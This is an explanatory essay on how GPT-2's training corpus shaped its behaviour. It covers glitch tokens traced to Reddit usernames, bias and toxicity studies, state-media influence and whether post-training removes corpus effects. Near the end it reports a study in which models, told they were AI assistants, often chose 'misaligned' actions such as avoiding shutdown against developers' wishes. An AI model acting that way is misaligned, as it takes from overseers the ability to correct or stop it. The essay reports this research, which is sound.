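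The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Without a hint, nothing prompted GPT-2 to stop continuing the article, and new sentences naturally share fewer words with a summary of the old ones. "In short:" might have worked just as well, but the paper doesn't report trying any other hint. The hint clearly changed GPT-2's output, but it didn't make the model good at summarising, since its summaries barely beat three random sentences from the article.

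### Reddit usernames in the vocabulary

Some entries in GPT-2's vocabulary look like traces of Reddit. In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* that GPT-3 couldn't repeat certain tokens. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", for example, it answered "distribute". They note in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that GPT-3 uses the same vocabulary as GPT-2.

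SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit user. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces several of the odd tokens to the leading members of r/counting, a forum where people count upwards together, one number per comment. According to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, the token " davidjl" probably comes from the user davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts there. Other odd tokens come from the code of online shops, game logs and a Japanese mobile game called *Puzzle & Dragons*.

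Byte pair encoding gives a string its own token only if the string is frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary, but a model learns to use a token only if that token appears in its training text. A popular explanation for the odd tokens is therefore that OpenAI built the vocabulary from text that included Reddit comments and later left those comments out of training. If so, the usernames came from a different corpus than the one GPT-2 was trained on.

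#### Which text was the vocabulary built from?

The GPT-2 paper doesn't specify which text was used to build the model's tokens, but Gao and colleagues, who built the Pile, state that it was WebText. Tests of the tokens support this to some extent. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for tokens that models had hardly seen in training. They used each model's parameters to pick out suspicious tokens, then checked whether the model could repeat them. They counted a token as confirmed if the probability the model gave it never reached 1 per cent.

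| Model using GPT-2's vocabulary | Confirmed, of 999 tested |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, medium | 49 |
| GPT-2, largest | 67 |
| Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-J | 200 |

The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reused GPT-2's vocabulary but trained on other text. It was not confirmed as under-trained in GPT-2, whose training text apparently contained the name often enough for the model to repeat it. This would be expected if the vocabulary came from WebText or something close to it.

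GPT-2 failed on some parts of usernames, such as " TheNitrome". The vocabulary also contains " TheNitromeFan", so when the full name appears, the program that divides text into tokens uses the longer token instead of the shorter one. The failure therefore doesn't mean that the name was missing from WebText. The same thing happens with ordinary words. *A new class of glitch tokens* reports that " practition" is rare as a token because " practitioner" has its own.

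WebText could also have contained the usernames without containing Reddit's comments. Readers of Rumbelow and Watkins's post found a file on the code-sharing site GitHub that listed many of the r/counting names. A few very repetitive documents of this kind, like the Pastebin page, could have made a name frequent. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a separate collection of Reddit comments, but only OpenAI could confirm which is correct.

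#### Estimating the mix from the vocabulary

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate what kinds of text a vocabulary came from. Byte pair encoding always merges the most frequent pair next, so the order of the merges shows which pairs were more common.

Suppose, for illustration, that pair A occurs 8 times per 1,000 characters in web text and twice in books, while pair B occurs 4 times in web text and 6 times in books. If w is the share of web text and the program merged A before B, then:

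8w + 2(1 − w) ≥ 4w + 6(1 − w)

This means that w is at least one half. A real vocabulary gives thousands of such inequalities, which together narrow the estimate.

For GPT-2's vocabulary, the method gave an estimate of 99.1 per cent English text, which is consistent with OpenAI's language filter. It also gave estimates of 83.6 per cent web text and 15.4 per cent books, although OpenAI never mentioned adding books to WebText. Hayase and colleagues suggest that WebText may have contained more books than OpenAI found in its checks.

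The method may also overestimate the share of books. In tests on known mixtures of five kinds of English text, its typical error was about 1 percentage point, but those tests used samples from the same sources as the mixtures. The GPT-2 estimate relied on Common Crawl to represent web text, and polished journalism linked on Reddit may look more like a book than the average web page does. The method also gave 23.1 per cent books for the vocabulary of Meta's LLaMA, whose reported training data was 4.5 per cent books. Meta may have built that vocabulary from different text, as Hayase and colleagues propose, but an overestimate would explain both the GPT-2 and LLaMA results.

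### What GPT-2 predicts badly

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on all 22 parts of the Pile, from patents to chat logs, and scored its predictions in bits per byte. A score of 1 means the model gave each byte a typical probability of 1/2, and a score of 2 means 1/4, so lower scores are better.

It is tempting to conclude that the parts with the worst scores were missing from WebText. But some text is harder to predict than other text however much of it a model has seen, as Gao and colleagues point out. They dealt with this for GPT-3 by using a model trained on the Pile as a reference. The same idea works roughly for GPT-2, because they also trained a model of similar size, with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 gigabytes of the Pile:

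| Part of the Pile | Largest GPT-2 | Model trained on the Pile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 1.65 | 0.56 | +1.09 |
| Generated maths problems | 2.44 | 1.52 | +0.92 |
| European Parliament, 21 languages | 1.77 | 1.12 | +0.64 |
| Enron company emails | 1.42 | 0.83 | +0.59 |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 1.14 | 0.79 | +0.34 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 1.60 | 1.41 | +0.19 |
| Wikipedia | 0.97 | 0.90 | +0.07 |
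| Books3 | 1.03 | 1.07 | −0.04 |
| OpenWebText2 | 0.92 | 0.99 | −0.08 |

GPT-2 does almost as badly on the chat logs as on code. But the model trained on the Pile also does badly on them, so GPT-2's poor result there is mostly because chat is hard to predict. The large differences between the two models on code, maths problems, European languages and company emails are better signs of what WebText lacked.

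These gaps have different causes. The language filter explains the European Parliament result. Few people would have posted links to a company's internal emails. The code result is harder to explain, because GitHub ranks fourth on OpenAI's list of WebText domains. The text extractors may have dropped much of the code or spoiled its layout. The GitHub score is also uncertain, because the medium-sized GPT-2 did much better (1.32) than the largest one.

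GPT-2 beat the comparison model on pages linked from Reddit, as expected, and also on books. The results on books are consistent with Hayase and colleagues' estimate, but they could also come from differences in how long or how well the two models were trained. A difference of 0.04 is too small to decide between these explanations.

### GPT-2's picture of men, women and work

Researchers have also looked for prejudice in GPT-2's output. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave the smallest model prompts such as "The Black person worked as" and "The woman was known for". They classified the continuations by "regard", meaning whether a sentence makes people think better or worse of the group it mentions. Regard differs from tone. For example, standard software rates the tone of "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, but the sentence shows low regard.

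In sentences about jobs, GPT-2 produced more negative continuations for Black people, women and gay people than for white people, men and straight people. In sentences about respect, it produced more negative continuations for men than for women. The automatic classifier that rated the continuations was right about 79 per cent of the time on a test set of only 30 sentences, so small differences in its results aren't reliable.

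Sheng and colleagues also tested an older Google model trained on news, and found it less biased overall than GPT-2. The training text may explain the difference, but the Google model also had a different architecture, so comparing the two models can't separate the effects of text and architecture.

#### Comparing GPT-2 with the labour market

Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, collected 396,000 completions of prompts such as "The woman works as a" from the smallest GPT-2 and compared the jobs in them with US labour statistics for 2019. They found that GPT-2 softened or exaggerated the differences between men's and women's jobs, depending on the measure.

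For individual jobs, GPT-2's predicted proportions of men and women were fairly close to the real ones, and its errors tended towards an equal split. Its predicted share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points too high in jobs where women were less than a quarter of the workers, and 6.5 points too low where they were more than three-quarters.

GPT-2 exaggerated how concentrated women and men are in a few jobs. Its five most common jobs for women were waitress, nurse, maid, receptionist and teacher, which made up 41 per cent of its answers for women. The five most common jobs of real American women accounted for 17 per cent. For men, GPT-2's top five made up 24 per cent. The paper gives the real figure for men as 10 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another, so it is unclear whether GPT-2 exaggerated proportionally more for women.

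These results are compatible. Suppose 8 of every 100 women and 1 of every 100 men are nurses. If there are equal numbers of men and women, 89 per cent of nurses are women. If a model describes 16 of every 100 women and 4 of every 100 men as nurses, only 80 per cent of its nurses are women, but a woman is twice as likely to be a nurse in its text as in the population.

Neither result shows whether GPT-2 reproduces the proportions in its training text, because both compare the model with employment statistics rather than with WebText. A newspaper may mention that a nurse is a man because this is unusual, which Kirk and colleagues suggest as a reason for the softening. Waitresses may also be more common in stories than in employment statistics. GPT-2 could therefore have copied WebText's proportions exactly and still differed from the statistics in both ways.

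Some of the clustering may not come from the training text. Kirk and colleagues generated text with the default settings, which include a limit that lets the program choose only from the most probable tokens at each step. This limit, which is part of the post-prediction code rather than the scraper, removes rare jobs and makes common ones more common.

A better test would count how often OpenWebText, or the sample of WebText that OpenAI released, describes women and men as having each job, and compare those counts with the probabilities GPT-2 gives to each job before any such limit applies. This would show whether GPT-2 exaggerates or reduces the imbalance in its source.

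## Experiments that change the training text and keep the model fixed

Researchers cannot tell from traces in GPT-2's output how the model would have behaved with different training text. To find out, they need an experiment in which only the corpus changes.

Influence, on this approach, is a counterfactual. It is the difference in behaviour between models that are alike in everything but their corpus. Let T be the training program, D₀ and D₁ two corpora, and r whatever chance decides, such as the starting values of the parameters. If b measures some behaviour of the trained model, for example how often it writes insults, then the influence of using D₁ instead of D₀ is:

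average of b(T(D₁, r)) − average of b(T(D₀, r))

Both averages cover many values of r because two models trained on the same corpus also differ a little. If a model's score typically varies by 2 points between training runs, the gap between two models, one trained on each corpus, will typically vary by about 2.8 points even if the corpora are equally good. A gap of 3 points is therefore weak evidence that one corpus is better.

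The definition compares two corpora, so "the influence of forum pages" is unclear until the researcher specifies what, if anything, replaces them. After removing a tenth of a corpus, a researcher can train on less text or repeat other documents to fill the gap. Text can also be added, either by letting the corpus grow or by taking something else out. These choices can lead to different results.

### From scratch, further training or correlation

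Training from scratch comes closest to the definition, because the researchers control every document the model learns from. It also takes a lot of computing time. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. The researchers had enough computing time for only one run per corpus, so they couldn't directly measure the variation between runs.

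Continued pretraining, which trains an existing model further on chosen text, takes much less compute than training from scratch, but the new text comes last and in concentrated form. Tice and colleagues tested how much this matters by mixing the same kind of documents into either the whole of pretraining or only its end. Before any post-training, 500 million tokens at the end changed the model's behaviour more than about 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout. An experiment with continued pretraining therefore probably exaggerates the effect the same documents would have if they were scattered through an ordinary corpus.

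Researchers can also compare existing models with their training corpora, without training anything. This is often the only option for commercial models. But such models differ in size, design and post-training as well as in their training text, so a correlation is the weakest of these kinds of evidence.

### Training GPT-2 further on toxic and non-toxic pages

Gehman and colleagues, who measured the toxicity of WebText, also ran an experiment on GPT-2 itself. They continued the pretraining of the smallest version on about 150,000 documents from OpenWebText. One copy of the model received non-toxic documents and another received toxic ones. They then had each model write 25 short continuations for each of about 100,000 sentence openings, and recorded how often at least one of the 25 was toxic:

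| Model | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Further trained on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Further trained on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The fairest comparison is between the two retrained copies, because the original had no extra training. On harmless prompts they differ by 54 percentage points, a large effect for a small amount of text.

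The scores look high because each prompt gives the model 25 chances to produce toxic text. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a score of 0.48 would mean that 2.6 per cent of continuations were toxic, and the figures for the retrained copies would be 1.0 and 5.7 per cent. Prompts vary in risk, so the true averages are higher than these estimates.

The experiment is also circular, because the same program, Perspective API, chose the training documents and graded the output. The program is biased against sentences that mention minorities, so the "non-toxic" copy may have learned partly to avoid such subjects.

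Simple post-prediction code had a weaker effect. Blocking a list of banned words from GPT-2's output lowered the score on harmless prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43. PPLM, a more elaborate method that steers the model as it writes, lowered it to 0.17, but the team sampled only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM, so it had fewer chances to fail.

Gehman and colleagues also report that a model "trained on just Wikipedia" was nearly as toxic as the others when prompted, with a score of 0.44 on harmless prompts. This doesn't show that a carefully chosen corpus makes little difference, because their own description shows that the model was CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, run with a marker that asks for text in the style of Wikipedia. The same weights scored 0.50 with a marker that asks for web text. The comparison therefore measures the effect of changing a label in the prompt, which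 was small, and not the effect of training on Wikipedia alone.

### The same recipe with different pages

Before OpenAI released the largest GPT-2, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described in *OpenGPT-2* a replica they had trained from scratch on OpenWebText. It had 1.5 billion parameters and cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They reported "similar perplexities over most datasets" to those of OpenAI's model.

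The two corpora came from similar recipes but contained partly different text. The recipes weren't identical either. Gokaslan and colleagues noticed that every document in OpenAI's public sample of WebText had between 40 and 1,024 tokens, whereas theirs had a minimum of 128 and no upper limit. (They also say that they removed Wikipedia, a step missing from the published description of OpenWebText.)

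This suggests that for average predictions, the method of gathering text matters more than the particular pages. A model learns much the same grammar, common facts and style from one large sample of news stories and blog posts as from another. The comparison is imperfect because the team took most of its training settings from a different model, Grover, so the corpus wasn't the only thing that changed. The effects of the two differences could have cancelled out, though it would be a coincidence if they did so on most of the tests.

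Perplexity also does not show what a model learned from single documents. For example, GPT-2 memorised a random identifier from one document, and it could not have learned that identifier from a similar page. The choice of individual pages therefore matters much more for rare facts and private details than for general ability.

Comparing OpenGPT-2 with GPT-2 can't show how much choosing pages by their Reddit links mattered, because both models were trained on pages chosen that way. Measuring that effect requires a model trained without the Reddit-linked pages.

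### Missing sources, old text and filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained such a model as one of 28 they built from scratch. Each had 1.5 billion parameters, like the largest GPT-2. For each test, they then gave all the models the same further training, so any consistent difference between them had to come from the pretraining text.

Nine of the models learned from the Pile with one kind of source left out:

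| Source removed | Share of the text | Question answering | Toxic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-linked pages (OpenWebText2) | 6.9% | −1.4% | −5.2% |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7% | −6.2% |
| Common Crawl pages | 26.9% | −4.8% | not compared here |

The changes are relative to a model trained on the whole Pile. Common Crawl supplied almost four times as much text as the Reddit links, and removing it lowered question-answering performance by a little over three times as much. Per token, pages that Reddit users had chosen therefore helped about as much as pages from the general crawl, and books helped nearly twice as much. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each removal, and leaving out social media raised the average score by 0.4 per cent, so the small differences may be due to chance.

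The model trained without Reddit-linked pages was also 1.5 per cent worse at recognising toxic language. The pages had apparently helped the model recognise such language as well as write it.

The age of the pretraining text had a modest but persistent effect on test scores. The team rebuilt the C4 corpus with cut-off dates in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and used dated news, tweets and scientific papers to test models trained on each version. Each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by 0.41 points on average, and by up to 0.73 points for news. At the average rate, a model whose text stopped in 2017 would lose about 2 points on a test from 2022. Models trained on recent text also did worse on old tests. Further training on text from the same year as the test didn't remove the effect, although the age of the text used there mattered about seven times as much as the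 age of the pretraining text.

The filters had side effects. A quality filter that removed the lowest-rated 9 per cent of C4 improved question answering by 2.5 per cent, but the resulting model wrote more toxic text. A toxicity filter reduced toxic writing but made the model worse at identifying toxic text. When this filter removed 24 per cent of C4, question answering also fell by 2.0 per cent, perhaps partly because the model had less text to learn from. But removing the least toxic 8 per cent raised question answering by 1.7 per cent, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

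### Partisan news and Reddit posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether a model picks up the politics of its training text. They continued the pretraining of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a Facebook model that fills in missing words, on six collections of similar size, each containing left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news sites or Reddit. They removed potentially hateful posts, so any effect had to come from ordinary partisan writing.

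They then gave the models 62 political statements and scored each model from −10 to 10 on social and economic scales. Both models generally moved left after training on left-wing text and right after training on right-wing text. The largest change was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts, almost a third of the scale. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

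The statements come from the Political Compass, a popular online quiz that critics have faulted for vague wording and unclear scoring. The training text also affected practical tasks, which is a stronger reason to take the results seriously. Feng and colleagues trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The version previously trained on left-wing news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 for the version trained on right-wing Reddit posts. On hate speech against white people, the right-wing version scored slightly higher, 86.9 to 86.2. These gaps are small, but they would change many decisions in a moderation system that handles millions of posts.

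#### What open corpora contain

Real corpora are less one-sided than the ones in Feng and colleagues' experiment. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, took large random samples from several open collections and used language models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral:

| Collection | Used for | Left | Right | Left per right |
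|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci, example answers | post-training Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci, paired answers | post-training Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Over 90 per cent of the documents in each collection were neutral, which mostly meant that they weren't about politics. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The imbalance may be larger than the table shows, because the classifier missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones.

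Ceron and colleagues also asked models with 7 to 12 billion parameters about eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and compared their answers with the positions in their training text. The average correlation was 0.88. Most of the models already showed this correlation before post-training.

These correlations are weaker evidence of influence than they appear, because each rests on only eight issues and the four pretraining collections correlate even more closely with one another, at 0.96 on average. A model's answers would therefore match a corpus it was not trained on almost as well as its own. The study is consistent with the idea that models absorb the politics of their training text, but only a retraining experiment could confirm it.

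The collections came from different sources and went through different filters, yet their text leaned the same way on every issue and differed only in how strongly. Partisan lean may depend more on the web as a whole than on the details of any one scraper.

### State media in the training text

The clearest recent evidence that an outside institution can influence a model through its corpus concerns the Chinese government. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a corpus audit, an experiment and tests of commercial models.

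The researchers began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches official ideology. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for long stretches of the same wording. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, as many as 24 per cent matched.

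Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from other parts of the web, where the text had spread by what a 2026 news item from Princeton's school of public affairs (SPIA) calls "recirculation". A scraper that blocked all those government and news sites would still have collected most of the copied text.

Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of three copies of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news that matched the scripted articles in topic and date, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then had standard post-training in English. The researchers asked each model 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and compared the answers with those of a model that had no extra pretraining. If the extra text had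 made no difference, each model would have given the more favourable answer about half the time.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Some of the effect therefore came from training on more Chinese text of any kind, and the wording of the scripted articles added to it. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

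The percentage measures how often one answer beat another, not by how much. Llama 2 had also seen relatively little Chinese, which probably made it easier to influence. The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to languages that share some of its characters, such as Japanese.

Commercial models show the pattern we would expect from this experiment. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, with the answers translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, and saw no difference on other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in that language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. These results are correlations,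 and people who write in a country's language may see its government differently for reasons other than state media. Together with the experiment and the audit of CulturaX, though, they are good evidence that state media have already influenced widely used models.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering to remove Russian state propaganda from a multilingual corpus. Its developers argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as LGBT rights, so even a fair sample of Russian web pages would over-represent the state's position. They filtered Russian text by topic, which can catch propaganda copied to unofficial sites that a list of banned domains would miss.

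### Does post-training wash out the corpus?

One objection is that people seldom use a model straight after pretraining. A company that dislikes something its model learned from the web can use post-training to change the model's behavior. On this view, the corpus supplies general knowledge, and post-training determines how the model acts.

The objection is weakest for knowledge that the corpus never contained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list. This took out about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents, and the team repeated some of the remaining text to make up the difference.

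The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two versions of a test of this knowledge, and their general abilities showed no clear loss. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training much better than models that had learned the material and then received post-training to suppress it. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid that suppression, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

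#### When toxic text makes a less toxic model

Habits of behaviour are a different matter. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models of 1 billion parameters from scratch on C4, and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and trained two models for each mixture. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the researchers gave them prompts designed to provoke toxic text:

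| Stage | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| After training on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| After training on paired answers | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Before post-training, the 4chan text raised the score by 15 points. After post-training on pairs of better and worse answers, the model trained on 4chan text scored about 17 points lower than the model trained without it.

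Li and colleagues think that a model has to learn what toxic language is before later training can reliably suppress it. They tested how well simple classifiers could detect toxic text from the models' internal activity. Average accuracy was 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model with the most 4chan text. That gain is small for explaining such a large reversal, though the most accurate parts of the network improved more. The benefit also had a limit, since a model with 20 per cent 4chan text scored 16.0, slightly worse than the one with 10 per cent.

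Removing toxic text can therefore backfire when the model is later post-trained. This doesn't mean developers should add abuse to their corpora. Training on example answers alone gave the 4chan model an advantage of only about 2 points, and anyone using the model without post-training would get the more toxic version.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that would reconcile these results with their own. Precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a filter can keep it out. A tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model may need examples of it to learn to avoid it. The next experiment supports only part of this hypothesis.

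#### Text about how AI systems behave

Tice and colleagues tested whether models imitate the AI behaviour described in their training text. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained one on an ordinary web corpus and another on the same corpus with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added about 1 per cent of synthetic documents to the ordinary corpus. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's corpus and well in the other's.

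The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. One action was always "misaligned", meaning that it served the AI's own interests against its developers' wishes, for example by avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the models chose it this often:

| Training text | Questions matching the synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
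| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it extended to situations the synthetic documents hadn't covered. The bad examples made little difference. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the models that scored 45 and 51 per cent may have had no settled tendency in either direction, rather than a learned tendency to misbehave.

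All four models then went through the same post-training, on over 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained with the good examples 9 per cent. Post-training had narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25. But the model trained with the bad examples now did better than the model trained on the ordinary corpus, much as the 4chan model had.

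Filtering reduced a tendency here, at least before post-training. We wouldn't expect that from O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis. The hypothesis better fits the effect of the bad examples, which seem to have made post-training more effective.

Some effects of the training text may survive post-training partly because post-training doesn't target them. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the safety examples dealt mainly with toxic language and requests for dangerous help, not with deception or the pursuit of power. Waight and colleagues' post-training was in English and didn't target opinions about China. Training aimed directly at these tendencies might have removed more of the text's effect. But developers can only target a tendency they know about, and they may never notice one that appears only in a language they don't test.

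Ceron and colleagues found that the data used to post-train Olmo 3 leaned further left than its pretraining data, and that the model's positions kept the same direction throughout. This also complicates the objection, because it suggests that post-training can strengthen what a model learned from its pretraining corpus as well as weaken it.

### How far the results apply to larger models

GPT-2 had no post-training, so the results for models without post-training apply to it most directly. The relevant result from the 4chan experiment is therefore the 15-point increase in toxicity, not the later reversal. Longpre and colleagues' models were the same size as the largest version of GPT-2, and Li and colleagues' were slightly smaller.

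Current commercial models are far larger than the ones in these experiments, and the available evidence suggests that larger models are more sensitive to quirks in their training text. The age of the text had an average effect of 0.41 points a year in models of 1.5 billion parameters and 0.08 in models of 20 million. In Waight and colleagues' tests, the more capable commercial models also showed a bigger difference between languages. GPT-3.5 gave the more favourable answer about China in Chinese 72.6 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 84.0 per cent, while the figures for two versions of Anthropic's Claude were 68.8 and 88.2 per cent. The companies changed more than the size of the model between versions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of scale. Waight and colleagues report that the language gap also appears in the newest models available when they published in 2026.

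The size of the corpus may matter more than the size of the model. Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents made up 1 per cent of the training text, or about 5.5 billion tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same share would require 100 billion tokens. WebText had about 10 billion tokens, at roughly four bytes per token, and would make up 0.1 per cent of such a corpus. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a text's influence depends on its share of the corpus or whether a fixed number of documents is enough, however large the corpus. If influence depends on share, a collection like WebText now has little effect unless developers repeat it or use it to select other pages. Otherwise, a small collection could still matter.

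None of these retraining experiments included the long reinforcement learning that leading companies now use, which could override more of what the corpus taught. But Tice and colleagues cite other research in which models tended to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour, more strongly when the models were larger and had trained on more text. The experiments described here did not directly test either possibility.

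The models also had only to choose between two written actions, which is simpler than the hours-long work people now give to AI agents. Models of 6.9 billion parameters can't do such work well enough to be tested on it. The direction of an effect is therefore more likely than its size to carry over to current models.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about the missing biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Many current systems can search the web while they answer, so a page that a scraper left out of the corpus can still affect what they write if the search finds it.
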